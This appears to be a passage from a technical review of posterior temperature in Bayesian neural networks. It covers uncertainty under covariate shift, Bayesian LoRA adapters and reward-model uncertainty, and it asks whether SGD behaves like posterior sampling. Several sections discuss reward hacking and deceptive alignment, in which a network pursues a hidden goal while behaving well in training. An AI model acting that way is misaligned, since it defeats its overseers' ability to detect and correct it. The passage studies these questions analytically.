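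An example that ranks high only at lower temperatures may matter for a fine distinction or a rare behaviour, so the auditor should keep it on the list for inspection. Before claiming that it caused the behaviour, the auditor should retrain or fine-tune the model without it and similar examples, and compare the result with removing the same number of examples at random.

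## How temperature changes uncertainty estimates

Researchers usually use warm posteriors to measure complexity and influence, but they tune uncertainty estimates for predictive performance on held-out data, which often favours cold posteriors. The main risk is therefore that a model shows too little uncertainty. Ordinary test results may not reveal this, because people use "good uncertainty" to mean three different properties.

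Likelihood is the log-probability that the averaged prediction gives to held-out outcomes. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so about 80% of the predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Predictions can have a low ECE without being useful. If half of all film reviews are positive, a model that gives every review a 50% chance of being positive is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

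Disagreement among networks sampled from the posterior measures epistemic uncertainty and should grow on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that in one posterior every network gives two classes equal probability, while in another half the networks give the first class 99% and the other half give it 1%. The averaged prediction is 50% in both cases, so likelihood and calibration are identical. A common measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0 for the first posterior and 0.64 for the second, out of a maximum of 0.69.

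### Better scores with less disagreement

Cooling can improve likelihood and calibration while making disagreement far too small. In the earlier 1,024-parameter regression based on the work of Odgers and colleagues, for example, cooling the mean-field approximation to T = 0.011 gives the correct variance of 0.01 along the data. But it also gives 0.01 at right angles to the data, where the exact variance is 1.

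The table adds measurement noise with a variance of 0.1 and averages over true parameters drawn from the prior. All inputs have length 1. Familiar inputs lie along the data, and unfamiliar ones lie at right angles to it.

| | Mean-field, T = 1 | Mean-field, T = 0.011 | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs: log loss | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Familiar inputs: outcomes inside the 90% interval | Nearly 100% | 90% | 90% |
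| Unfamiliar inputs: standard deviation across samples | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar inputs: outcomes inside the 90% interval | 89% | 40% | 90% |

The cold approximation matches the exact posterior on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones its 90% intervals contain only 40% of the outcomes. A researcher who tuned the temperature on held-out data from the training distribution would choose the cold setting and see no sign of this problem.

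Most published results on how temperature affects calibration concern familiar inputs. Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling improved ECE on both CIFAR-10 and IMDB, and that it also improved the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. These results cover ordinary test images and reviews, so they do not show how cooling affected disagreement on unfamiliar ones.

In Izmailov and colleagues' HMC experiment on IMDB, accuracy and likelihood favoured T = 1, but ECE was slightly better at colder temperatures. They also found that averaging samples that disagree can produce a calibrated prediction. For some CIFAR-10 images, individual HMC samples gave the correct class a probability near 1 or near 0, but their average was well calibrated. If cooling left only samples that agreed, their average could become as overconfident as the individual samples.

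### A direction the data never covered

Bayesian linear regression shows exactly what each form of tempering does where there are no data. Suppose that y is θ′x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and that the prior gives every parameter variance s². The posterior's precision matrix is

(1/σ²) Σ xᵢxᵢ′ + (1/s²) I

where the sum runs over the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. Let v be a direction of length 1 in which no training input has any component, so that xᵢ′v = 0 for every i. Multiplying the matrix by v removes the data term and leaves v/s². The posterior variance along v is therefore s², the same as in the prior.

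Likelihood tempering multiplies only the data term by β. That term adds no precision along v, so the variance there stays at s² at every temperature. Full tempering multiplies both terms by β, which gives a precision of β/s² and a variance of Ts². At T = 0.01, the standard deviation falls from s to s/10. If s² and σ² are both 1, the researcher, who has no measurements along v, would normally need 99 to get that reduction.

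Most directions have some data. Let c be the precision that the data contribute in a given direction, with a prior variance of 1:

| Data precision c | Variance at T = 1 | Likelihood tempering, T = 0.01 | Full tempering, T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.091 | 0.0091 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Where data are plentiful, the two forms differ by about 0.01%. Held-out inputs from the training distribution have no component along v, so the variance along v does not affect predictions for them. Testing on ordinary data therefore cannot distinguish the two forms, although their variances on an unfamiliar input may differ by a factor of 100.

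Likelihood tempering can also understate uncertainty. In the row with c = 0.1, the data are equivalent to a tenth of one measurement, but likelihood tempering weights them as ten and cuts the variance by a factor of ten. It preserves the prior's uncertainty only where c is far below T/s².

Full tempering keeps the ranking of inputs by epistemic uncertainty in this model, because it multiplies every epistemic variance by T. A rule that flags the most uncertain 1% of inputs would therefore flag the same ones at any temperature. A rule with a fixed threshold can flag different inputs as the temperature changes. For example, a threshold of 0.5 on the standard deviation flags an input along v at T = 1 but not under full tempering at T = 0.01. The ranking can also change if the score includes noise as well as epistemic uncertainty, because cooling the parameters shrinks only the epistemic part.

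Van der Vaart and colleagues warn that when an agent explores using uncertainty bounds, bounds that are too tight can do more harm than bounds that are too loose. In their own experiments, however, cooling the posterior raised reward.

### Why accurate averaging can fail on corrupted inputs

A posterior at T = 1 keeps the prior's full uncertainty wherever data are missing, but it can still predict poorly on corrupted inputs. In the HMC study, the T = 1 posterior was the least robust of five methods compared on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. When the corruption was strong, a single SGD network did better than an average of 720 HMC samples. With the strongest pixelation, the HMC average reached 44% accuracy, while an ordinarily trained network reached 69%. On clean images, the HMC average was more accurate by over five percentage points.

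*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to input directions that the training data do not cover. In MNIST, the corner pixels of every training image are black, with value zero, so the first-layer weights attached to them do not affect the likelihood. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior is identical to their prior. When a test image has noise in its corners, each sampled network multiplies that noise by weights drawn from the prior and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights drives these weights to zero, so the network ignores the noise.

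Black pixels are one case of a more general problem. If some weighted sum of the inputs is constant across the training data, the corresponding combination of first-layer weights and bias keeps its prior distribution. The same holds for convolutional layers when the weighted sum is constant across all small patches of the images.

The team tested this explanation by adding noise to MNIST images along selected directions. Along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, noise badly hurt the HMC average but barely affected the ordinary network. Along the 50 directions in which they varied most, the two were similarly robust. This is strong evidence for the explanation because it predicts which noise should matter.

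In large networks, the data may constrain many directions in weight space weakly or not at all. In the original HMC study, most weights had nearly the same standard deviation in the posterior as in the prior. That alone does not prove that the data left them unconstrained, because a weight can vary widely even when the data fix its relation to other weights.

In a linear model, random weights in directions the training data doesn't cover average to zero, so they widen the interval without changing the mean prediction. In a network with nonlinear layers, they can also change the averaged prediction, which lowers accuracy.

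Cooling only sometimes makes a network more robust to corrupted images. In the original study, a small fully connected network at T = 0.001 was about as robust to noise on MNIST as an SGD network. This fits the derivation, since full tempering at that temperature cuts the standard deviation of an unused weight by a factor of about 32. In the later study, T = 0.01 improved accuracy under some kinds of noise but lowered it on images with changed brightness or added stripes. The average gain across all corruptions was not significant on MNIST and was marginal on CIFAR-10.

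The proposed remedy changes the prior instead. The EmpCov prior gives first-layer weights the covariance αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the scale and ε is a small constant. The prior variance is only ε along directions in which the inputs never vary. Other directions keep a wide prior, whereas full tempering would narrow the prior in every direction. EmpCov improved robustness for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional one on CIFAR-10, and made them competitive with an ensemble of ordinarily trained networks. The fix is partial, because the CIFAR-10 network still did worse than ordinary training on images with altered contrast, and a convolutional network on MNIST needed a second specially designed prior.

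EmpCov also has a drawback for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It makes the sampled networks all ignore features that did not vary in training, which is right for stray noise in the corner of an image but wrong if the new feature matters. Robust accuracy requires weights near zero in directions the training data did not cover, but detection through disagreement requires those weights to vary across the networks, so no single prior scale or temperature can fully serve both purposes.

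### Bayesian adapters for language models

A large language model has too many weights for most posterior methods, so recent work places a posterior over a small add-on. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and learns a correction to selected layers, in the form of a product of two thin matrices. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, compared Bayesian versions of LoRA on language models and on models that also take images. Each method controls the spread of its posterior differently, as does *BaLoRA* (2026), whose weight variance depends on the input:

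| Method | What sets the posterior's spread | Source of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| BLoB | Standard Gaussian prior, and a weight on the divergence from it | Original code |
| ScalaBL | Prior over a small vector, and a weight on the divergence from it | Original code |
| Laplace-LoRA | Gaussian prior with precision λ | Original code |
| Training-Free Bayesianization (TFB) | One noise scale for all adapted layers | Search from 0.001 to 0.2 for the largest scale that keeps the training loss within a 0.3% tolerance |
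| *BaLoRA* | Weakly informative prior, and a variance that depends on the input | Prior from earlier work |

For Laplace-LoRA, the variance in a direction the data don't constrain is 1/λ, so the adapter's uncertainty there depends only on λ. TFB's noise scale has to be small enough for the directions that affect the training loss most, so its spread may be far too small in the unconstrained directions.

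In BLoB and ScalaBL, the weight on the divergence acts as a temperature, but its value is not T. If a program trains on batches of 4 from a set of 640 examples and adds up the loss within each batch, the ordinary posterior (T = 1) corresponds to a weight of 4/640, or about 0.006, and a weight of 1 corresponds to T = 160. If the program averages the loss within each batch instead, T = 1 corresponds to a weight of 1/640. Readers therefore need the batch size, the number of examples and the way the code combines losses to calculate the temperature from a published weight.

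On familiar questions, much of the benefit of these methods is available without a posterior. Samplawski and colleagues included an ordinary LoRA model with softmax temperature scaling, fitted on validation data. These are the results for two sizes of the Qwen3 language model on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Method | ECE, 0.6 billion parameters | ECE, 1.7 billion | Log loss, 0.6 billion | Log loss, 1.7 billion |
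|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 0.363 | 0.200 | 3.96 | 1.97 |
| Ordinary LoRA with softmax scaling | 0.084 | 0.064 | 1.06 | 0.66 |
| BLoB | 0.045 | 0.072 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| ScalaBL | 0.122 | 0.072 | 1.02 | 0.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.057 | 0.183 | 1.03 | 0.74 |
| TFB | 0.224 | 0.145 | 2.03 | 1.23 |

For the smaller model, softmax scaling cut ECE by 77% and log loss by 73%. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reported reductions of up to 84% and 76% compared with standard LoRA, on models of 7 to 30 billion parameters. The models and tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. But large reductions relative to an uncalibrated model are weak evidence that the posterior itself captured anything useful.

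On Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, the Bayesian methods had better uncertainty scores than ordinary LoRA when the training set was small, but the scores of all methods converged as it grew from 160 to 10,234 examples.

Samplawski's team also tested active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people label next. The models had to match a plotted curve to its formula. Each run began with 10 labelled examples and added 10 per round. The Bayesian methods chose examples with high disagreement, and the others chose those with high entropy. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a better log loss, and their ranking differed from the one on familiar questions. This is the benchmark's best evidence that disagreement is useful, but each method both chose the examples and learned from them, so some of the gain may have come from learning better from few examples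 rather than from choosing better ones.

The team's ablations varied the LoRA rank and the model family but not the prior scale or the weight on the divergence, so it is unclear how much the methods' ranking depends on these inherited settings. Varying them would be most informative on unfamiliar inputs, where the prior should matter most according to the derivation.

### Uncertainty in reward models

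Developers often train language models with a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons, and the language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Estimates of epistemic uncertainty could help by showing which predicted rewards are based on little evidence.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several such models, including ensembles and a Bayesian linear layer with a Gaussian prior. Each model gives an answer a reward r and an uncertainty u, with bounds r ± κu for some scaling factor κ. In a linear layer with a Gaussian posterior, full tempering multiplies u by √T, so T and κ affect the bounds only through κ√T. For example, T = 0.01 with κ = 10 gives the same bounds as T = 1 with κ = 1. Interpreting either value therefore requires knowing the other. Likelihood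 tempering, by contrast, changes how uncertain an unfamiliar answer is relative to a familiar one, and no choice of κ can undo that.

The paper measures the calibration of both the predictions and the bounds. Its measure for the bounds penalises a lower bound only if it is too high and an upper bound only if it is too low, so extremely wide bounds would score perfectly. A very warm posterior could pass this test and be useless. The paper also uses a ranking score, which prevents this by rewarding confident correct preferences and penalising confident wrong ones. In its experiments, the size and initialisation of the model mattered most.

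Temperature has a larger effect when training depends on the probability that a reward comparison is wrong. In reinforcement learning, an answer's advantage measures how much better it is than the alternatives, and the sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a Gaussian posterior over the reward model's last layer, with prior precision λ. Averaging the advantage over this posterior leaves the training update unchanged, so uncertainty affects training only through a quantity such as the probability that the advantage has the wrong sign.

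Full tempering badly distorts the estimated chance that an advantage has the wrong sign. Suppose an advantage is one standard deviation above zero at T = 1, which means a 16% chance that it is actually negative. At T = 0.01, it is ten standard deviations above zero, and the calculated chance is almost zero. A filter meant to remove doubtful comparisons would then keep this one.

Lower uncertainty is not always the more dangerous error, however. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) analyses a standard objective that maximises reward minus a price b for moving away from a reference model. One Bayesian way to handle an uncertain reward r is to average exp(r/b) over its distribution, which raises the effective reward of uncertain answers. If r is approximately Gaussian with mean μ and variance u², the effective reward is

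μ + u²/(2b)

With b = 0.1, the bonus is 0.2 when u = 0.2 and 5 when u = 1. Under this rule, a wide posterior rewards the language model for producing answers about which the reward model is uncertain, and cooling reduces that incentive. If the rule instead subtracts κu as a penalty, cooling weakens the protection against such answers. Whether it is safer to set the temperature too high or too low therefore depends on how training uses the uncertainty.

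Many methods also place the posterior over only a small part of the reward model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies a Laplace approximation to a final layer of about 512 parameters, freezes the rest of the network, and uses the resulting uncertainty to choose which comparisons people should label. If the frozen layers represent an unfamiliar answer the same way as a familiar one, the final layer will be equally certain about both, and changing the temperature cannot fix that. A posterior over LoRA adapters also covers parameters in earlier layers. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier work that used one to reduce reward hacking when a system picks the highest-scoring of several answers.

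### Whether calibration after training makes temperature irrelevant

Softmax scaling takes little compute and works well. It can correct overconfidence or underconfidence afterwards using validation data, so the posterior's temperature generally matters little for familiar inputs. Samplawski's team recommends softmax scaling to anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier.

Rescaling predictions fails for unfamiliar inputs, because one number fitted on familiar data applies the same correction everywhere. In the two-class example at the start, rescaling the averaged prediction of 50% leaves it at 50% in both posteriors, whether the networks agree or not. With two classes, softmax scaling of a single network can raise or lower confidence, but it can't change which inputs get more confidence than others.

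In one of the benchmark's tests, Samplawski's team added noise to medical images and asked yes-or-no questions about them. Ordinary LoRA remained confident in its wrong answers. The Bayesian methods were much less confident, and so was ordinary LoRA with softmax scaling. But scaling cannot have helped the model tell noisy images from clean ones, because it leaves the answers ranked in the same order of confidence. The high entropy of wrong answers could therefore reflect lower confidence across all answers. Comparing entropy on noisy and clean images would better test whether a method detects the noise.

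A researcher could instead rescale the disagreement, as κ does for reward bounds. In linear regression with a correct model, rescaling by the right factor would exactly reverse full tempering, but researchers can rarely estimate that factor from familiar data. For example, with a data precision of 10,000 and a noise variance of 1, epistemic uncertainty accounts for only 0.01% of the predictive variance, so measuring it would require an enormous validation set. The researcher could calibrate on unfamiliar data, but the result would apply only to inputs that are unfamiliar in a similar way.

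### Checks for abstaining, deferring and detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a system should withhold its least reliable answers on familiar inputs, the most relevant check is its accuracy on the remaining answers at several abstention rates. Calibration also matters if the system abstains below a fixed confidence threshold. Held-out data from the training distribution can test both, and a cold posterior that does well on these tests is a reasonable choice. The comparison should include a single network with softmax scaling, which may do just as well.

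Deferring to a person helps only if the person does better than the model on the cases it defers, which calibration does not test. If an image is too blurred for anyone to identify, the model has high aleatoric uncertainty and a person is unlikely to help, but if sampled networks confidently disagree, a person may well know the answer. The evaluation should therefore measure human and model accuracy separately for inputs with high disagreement and inputs with high entropy but little disagreement. It should also include unusual cases that are likely to arise in use, and the temperature and threshold should be fixed in advance.

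For detecting unfamiliar inputs, accuracy and calibration on familiar data are almost no evidence. The direct test is to mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and measure how often an unfamiliar one gets the higher uncertainty score. The HMC study did this for a CIFAR-10 classifier at T = 1, using low confidence as the score:

| Method | Images from CIFAR-100 | House numbers from SVHN |
|---|---|---|
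| HMC at T = 1 | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Ensemble of ordinarily trained networks | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN, a specialised detector | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance, a specialised detector | 0.882 | 0.991 |

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The posterior that classified corrupted images poorly detected unfamiliar ones moderately well, which confirms that robustness and detection need separate tests. The specialised detectors did much better on house numbers, so anyone planning to rely on a posterior for detection has to compare it with them first.

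These scores depend only on the ranking of inputs, but a deployed detector also needs a threshold, and full tempering can make a threshold useless without changing the ranking. Researchers should therefore report the share of unfamiliar inputs that the actual threshold catches. They can also test the detector by adding noise along directions in which the training inputs barely vary, as Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues did. Running this test with both forms of tempering at the same T would show how much of the model's apparent confidence comes from the tempered prior. If the detector flags the altered inputs under likelihood tempering but not under full tempering, the data did not justify treating them as familiar.

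## Whether trained networks behave like posterior samples

Developers train a network with SGD or a variant such as Adam rather than drawing it from a posterior. Some safety researchers still use posteriors to predict what training will produce. They argue that trained networks resemble posterior samples and that a posterior favours the simpler of two solutions with equal loss. If so, simplicity should help to predict what a network learns, including whether it learns the intended goal or one that only looks right during training.

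Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a complex solution that behaves as intended with a simple, misaligned one that has slightly higher loss. By the trade-off between loss and complexity, the posterior favours the simple solution as long as

n / log n < (difference in LLC) / (difference in loss)

So even if only the intended behaviour fits the data perfectly, the posterior can favour a shortcut when n is small. They expect such shortcuts to exist because human values involve many special cases and fine distinctions, and a rough heuristic might fit most training examples with fewer effective parameters.

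Deceptive alignment is a related worry. A network might pursue an unintended goal and behave well in training only because doing so serves that goal. Its training loss could equal that of a network with the intended goal, so the data could not distinguish the two. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hubinger and others, which points out that many ways of generalising fit the same training data. The likelihood of deception therefore depends on which generalisations training tends to favour.

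The weak point in the argument is applying results about posteriors to training. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to SGD. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that the solutions SGD favours change over training as those favoured by a posterior change with more data. They cite experiments on transformers that learned linear regression from examples in their input. These networks first approached a general solution with a low local learning coefficient (LLC), then moved to a memorising one with a higher LLC.

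Grokking goes the other way, from a high-LLC memorising solution to a low-LLC general one, on a fixed dataset. Both solutions have training loss near zero, so a posterior would have favoured the general solution throughout training. Stopping training early would have produced the solution that the posterior makes improbable. Cullen and colleagues therefore do not equate training time with sample size, and they treat which solution a posterior favours as a separate question from when SGD reaches it.

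### Counting the functions that training finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared SGD directly with Bayesian sampling. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They defined the function a network had learned as its labels for 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ possible functions.

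They trained the network a million times from random starting points, stopping each run at the first epoch with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. For the Bayesian comparison, they drew a million samples from the posterior of the Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network.

The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of SGD's results and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples. Each function's probabilities under the two methods usually agreed within a factor of ten, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of the results from each method. Similar correlations held for clothing images and film reviews, and for several other optimisers, including Adam.

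This is good evidence that, on these tasks, architecture matters more than the optimiser in determining which functions are likely. It is much weaker evidence about learned goals, because the test images came from the same source as the training images. A deceptive network and an honest one could give the same answers on these images, and the experiment would count them as the same function.

The comparison also provides little evidence about temperature. In the team's basic definition of the posterior, the likelihood is 1 if a function fits every training label and 0 otherwise, so raising it to the power β changes nothing. The digit experiment used a Gaussian likelihood to make sampling easier, but the team still compared only networks with no training errors, so the experiment did not test whether SGD would reach a simpler solution even if its loss were higher.

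SGD and Bayesian sampling agreed less when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. Functions found by both methods still accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of SGD's. SGD's average test error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the Bayesian samples. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the two methods agree when some functions occupy vastly more of parameter space than others, so that volume outweighs other influences on training. If an intended goal and a misaligned one occupy similar volumes, this result gives little reason to expect SGD to follow the posterior.

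Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish a strong hypothesis from a weaker one. The strong hypothesis, which they consider likely false for real networks, is that training samples from the posterior. The weaker one is that the chance of training ending in a low-loss area is proportional to the prior probability of that area's basin, regardless of what happens inside the basin. A basin is the region of parameter space from which training leads to the same low-loss area.

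To test whether volume is linked to generalisation, researchers trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters to fit CIFAR-10 while doing badly on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network had a smaller estimated volume of nearby parameter settings with similar behaviour than a normal network did. The difference appeared even when they measured volume using ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. This supports a link between volume and generalisation, but it does not show that training reaches basins in proportion to their volume, because an extra term in the loss had pushed the poisoned network to its solution.

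### The effective temperature of training

SGD is noisy because each step uses a random minibatch, and this noise can play the part of the noise that SGLD adds on purpose. Let L be the average loss per example, η the learning rate and B the batch size. Suppose that single-example gradients vary around their average with variance σ² in every parameter, independently (isotropic noise). Averaging over a batch reduces the variance to σ²/B, so each SGD step is

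−η∇L(θ) + η(σ/√B) ξ

where ξ is noise of variance 1. With no prior term, the SGLD step from the first section is

−(ε/2) n∇L(θ) + √(εT) ξ

The gradient parts match if ε = 2η/n, and the noise parts match if εT = η²σ²/B. Combining the two conditions gives

T = nησ²/(2B), or nβ = 2B/(ησ²)

With a small learning rate and a long enough run, the distribution of the parameters therefore settles to a density proportional to exp(−2BL/(ησ²)). *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) draws the same parallel with SGLD, provided the gradient noise is isotropic and does not depend on the parameters. If L includes a penalty on large weights, the formula scales that penalty along with the rest of the loss, which corresponds to full tempering.

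Momentum raises the temperature. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, show that if each step keeps 90% of the previous one, T is ten times higher. These are the values for B = 128 and n = 50,000:

| Noise variance σ² | Learning rate η | Momentum | nβ | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | None | 2,560 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | None | 256,000 | 0.2 |
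| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 256 | 195 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 25,600 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.001 | None | 256,000 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training could thus be warm or cold, depending on noise that a training recipe does not specify. This can reverse the safety argument's prediction. In the earlier example of a simple solution with loss 0.32 and a complex one with loss 0.30, the posterior switched between them at nβ ≈ 19,800. In the table's first row, the posterior favours the simple solution by a factor of about e^263, but in the second row, where only the noise variance differs, it overwhelmingly favours the complex one.

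The dataset size n does not appear in the formula for nβ. With a fixed learning rate and batch size, more data raises T but does not make the distribution sharper. So if SGD did sample this distribution, collecting more examples would not shift SGD from simple shortcuts to accurate solutions in the way Pepin Lehalleur's condition suggests. Lowering the learning rate would cause that shift, because it raises nβ.

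Some of Mingard's results fit the formula's dependence on η/B. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 128 to 512 increased the average test error from 2.20% to 2.67%. Also multiplying the learning rate by four, which restores the original ratio, brought the error down to 2.14%. This evidence is only suggestive, because the derivation does not cover Adam and the runs stopped too early to have settled.

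### Uneven noise and unfinished training

The formula gives one temperature only if the noise is the same in every direction. Near a minimum with a quadratic loss, take a direction with curvature h and noise variance σ_h². If the noise in different directions is independent, SGD's parameters settle to a variance of about

ησ_h²/(2Bh)

A tempered posterior would have variance 1/(nβh), so matching it gives each direction its own value of nβ, equal to 2B/(ησ_h²). Scherlis and Belrose note that real gradient noise is stronger in steep directions. If σ_h² is exactly proportional to the curvature h, then h cancels and the parameters spread equally far in steep and shallow directions, whereas a posterior would spread less in steep ones.

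In *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) measured gradient noise in small image classifiers. Nearly all of the noise was in 0.3% to 2% of the possible directions, so the effective temperature was close to zero in the rest. They prove that SGD's long-run distribution follows the loss only if the noise is isotropic (equal in all directions). Otherwise it follows a different function, whose minima need not be minima of the loss.

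Their proof assumes that SGD reaches a unique steady state and constrains the part of the motion that does not lower this function. That part should move the parameters in closed loops. When they trained a small network for 100,000 epochs, they found slow periodic movements that fit this prediction and that random diffusion would not produce.

Mandt and colleagues derive a learning rate that is the best compromise when the noise is uneven, based on the average noise variance over all directions. If the noise is isotropic, this rate gives exactly T = 1. For B = 128 and n = 50,000, the rate is about 0.005 when σ² = 1 and 0.5 when σ² = 0.01. They also show how to sample the exact posterior under uneven noise by multiplying each gradient by the inverse of the noise covariance matrix. That matrix is far too large to use for a modern network, and ordinary SGD does not include this correction.

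A more basic limitation for the safety argument is that their theory assumes the loss near the minimum is quadratic, with positive curvature in every direction. Every such minimum of a network with d parameters has a local learning coefficient (LLC) of d/2, so two solutions can differ in curvature but not in LLC. The neatest case for treating SGD as a posterior sampler therefore excludes the differences in complexity that the safety argument depends on.

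Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, extend the analysis to minima with flat directions. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that SGD settles locally into a tempered posterior. The amount of tempering depends on the local learning coefficient (LLC), which varies from region to region, so no single temperature describes the whole distribution.

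To test this, the team trained many small networks to separate two crescents of points and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD favoured a different cluster from the one favoured by an approximate posterior, but the two nearly agreed once the team applied its correction. However, the team had chosen a free scale in the correction based on how well the theory fitted SGD's results, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. The theory also does not cover Adam.

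Training also stops long before a sampler would converge. Ignoring noise, each step of SGD with learning rate 0.1 shrinks the distance to the minimum by a factor of about exp(−0.1h) in a direction with curvature h. After 100,000 steps, a direction with curvature 0.01 has converged, but one with curvature 0.00001 still has 90% of its initial distance. A trained network therefore keeps much of its random starting point in its flattest directions, whereas a posterior sample does not depend on where the sampler started. Most training schedules also lower the learning rate. A cut from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces the temperature T by a factor of 100, so the run would not have a single temperature even if the noise were isotropic.

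### Drift along the bottom of a valley

A posterior's greater weight on low-LLC solutions could still affect training if noise gradually moves a network from complex solutions to simpler ones. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, analyses this for Langevin dynamics, the continuous-time version of SGLD. The process starts at zero loss with a very large inverse temperature, so it stays close to the set of zero-loss solutions.

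One of Larsson's examples has two parameters, x and y, and the loss x⁴y². The loss is zero when either parameter is zero, so the solutions form two crossing lines. The LLC is 1/4 along the line x = 0, including at the crossing, and 1/2 on the rest of the line y = 0.

Suppose the process starts on the line y = 0, away from the crossing. The loss is zero along this line, so its gradient does not push x in either direction. But the noise keeps moving y slightly off zero, and the range of y with low loss has a width proportional to 1/x², so it is wider near the crossing. On average this pulls x towards zero at a rate of 2/|x|, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. The process reaches the crossing and then stays on the line with the lower LLC.

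For a general loss, Larsson sorts the zero-loss solutions into layers by their LLC and multiplicity. He derives a candidate for how the process moves within each layer as β grows. The equations suggest that the process passes only to more singular layers, which have either a lower LLC or the same LLC and a higher multiplicity. He does not prove that the process converges to this candidate or combine the movements in different layers into one process.

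The assumptions also limit what this implies for SGD. The noise must be isotropic, and the loss must be real-analytic, which rules out networks with common activation functions such as ReLU. The noise must also continue at zero loss, but in plain SGD it would stop there, because each example's loss is at its minimum and its gradient is therefore zero. Label noise or data augmentation can keep the gradients varying, but not isotropically.

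Even if the drift occurs in real training, it differs from sampling a posterior because it can reach only solutions connected to its starting point by a path of zero loss. It could therefore miss a much simpler solution elsewhere, even one that holds most of the posterior probability.

### What survives when the temperature is unknown

Arguments that the posterior favours a simple solution despite its higher loss, including Pepin Lehalleur's shortcut example, depend heavily on the temperature. The formula shows only that training could produce either the shortcut or the intended behaviour. Predicting which one requires an estimate of nβ and evidence that one value fits all the relevant directions.

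Arguments about solutions with exactly equal loss hold up better. When nβ is large, a tempered posterior favours the solution with the lower LLC by a factor of roughly nβ raised to the power of the difference in LLC, so temperature changes the strength of the preference but not its direction. However, the losses must be very close for this preference to hold. With an LLC difference of 10, the higher-LLC solution cancels it with a loss advantage of 0.03 per example at nβ = 2,560, or 0.0005 at nβ = 256,000.

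Deceptive alignment may meet this condition, since a deceptive network could match an honest one's training loss almost exactly. But the argument then needs to establish which network is simpler. A deceptive network could have a very simple goal, while the intended goal may be complicated. But it would also have to work out that behaving well in training serves its goal, which an honest network does not need to do. None of the studies above measured the LLC of either kind of solution, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stipulate that the misaligned solution is the simpler one. So posterior theory does not currently support predicting that training selects for or against deception.

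The best-supported version of the argument is the broadest one, that training strongly favours functions that occupy vastly more of parameter space. It does not depend on a precise temperature, and Mingard's experiments support it on small tasks. It helps explain why networks generalise at all, but it is too coarse to predict which of two goals a network will learn when both fit the training data.

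The bracket experiment by Wang and Murfet suggests that a posterior may predict such close cases poorly. If each of the 100 networks trained on the original data learned one of the two rules, their mean accuracy implies that about 31 checked the nesting and the rest counted brackets. A posterior would give these odds only if the free energies of the two solutions differed by about 0.8. At nβ = 2,560, an LLC difference of 1 contributes 7.8 to the free energy difference. The two free energies could still happen to be that close, but more likely the random starting points decided many of the runs.

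Researchers could test this without knowing σ² if they trained many networks on the same task with different learning rates η and batch sizes B. If SGD samples a tempered posterior, changing η and B by the same factor should leave the share of networks that learn each rule unchanged. If the two rules have equal loss, raising B/η tenfold should multiply the odds that a network learns the simpler rule by 10 to the power of the difference in LLC.

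## Bounds on harm computed from a posterior

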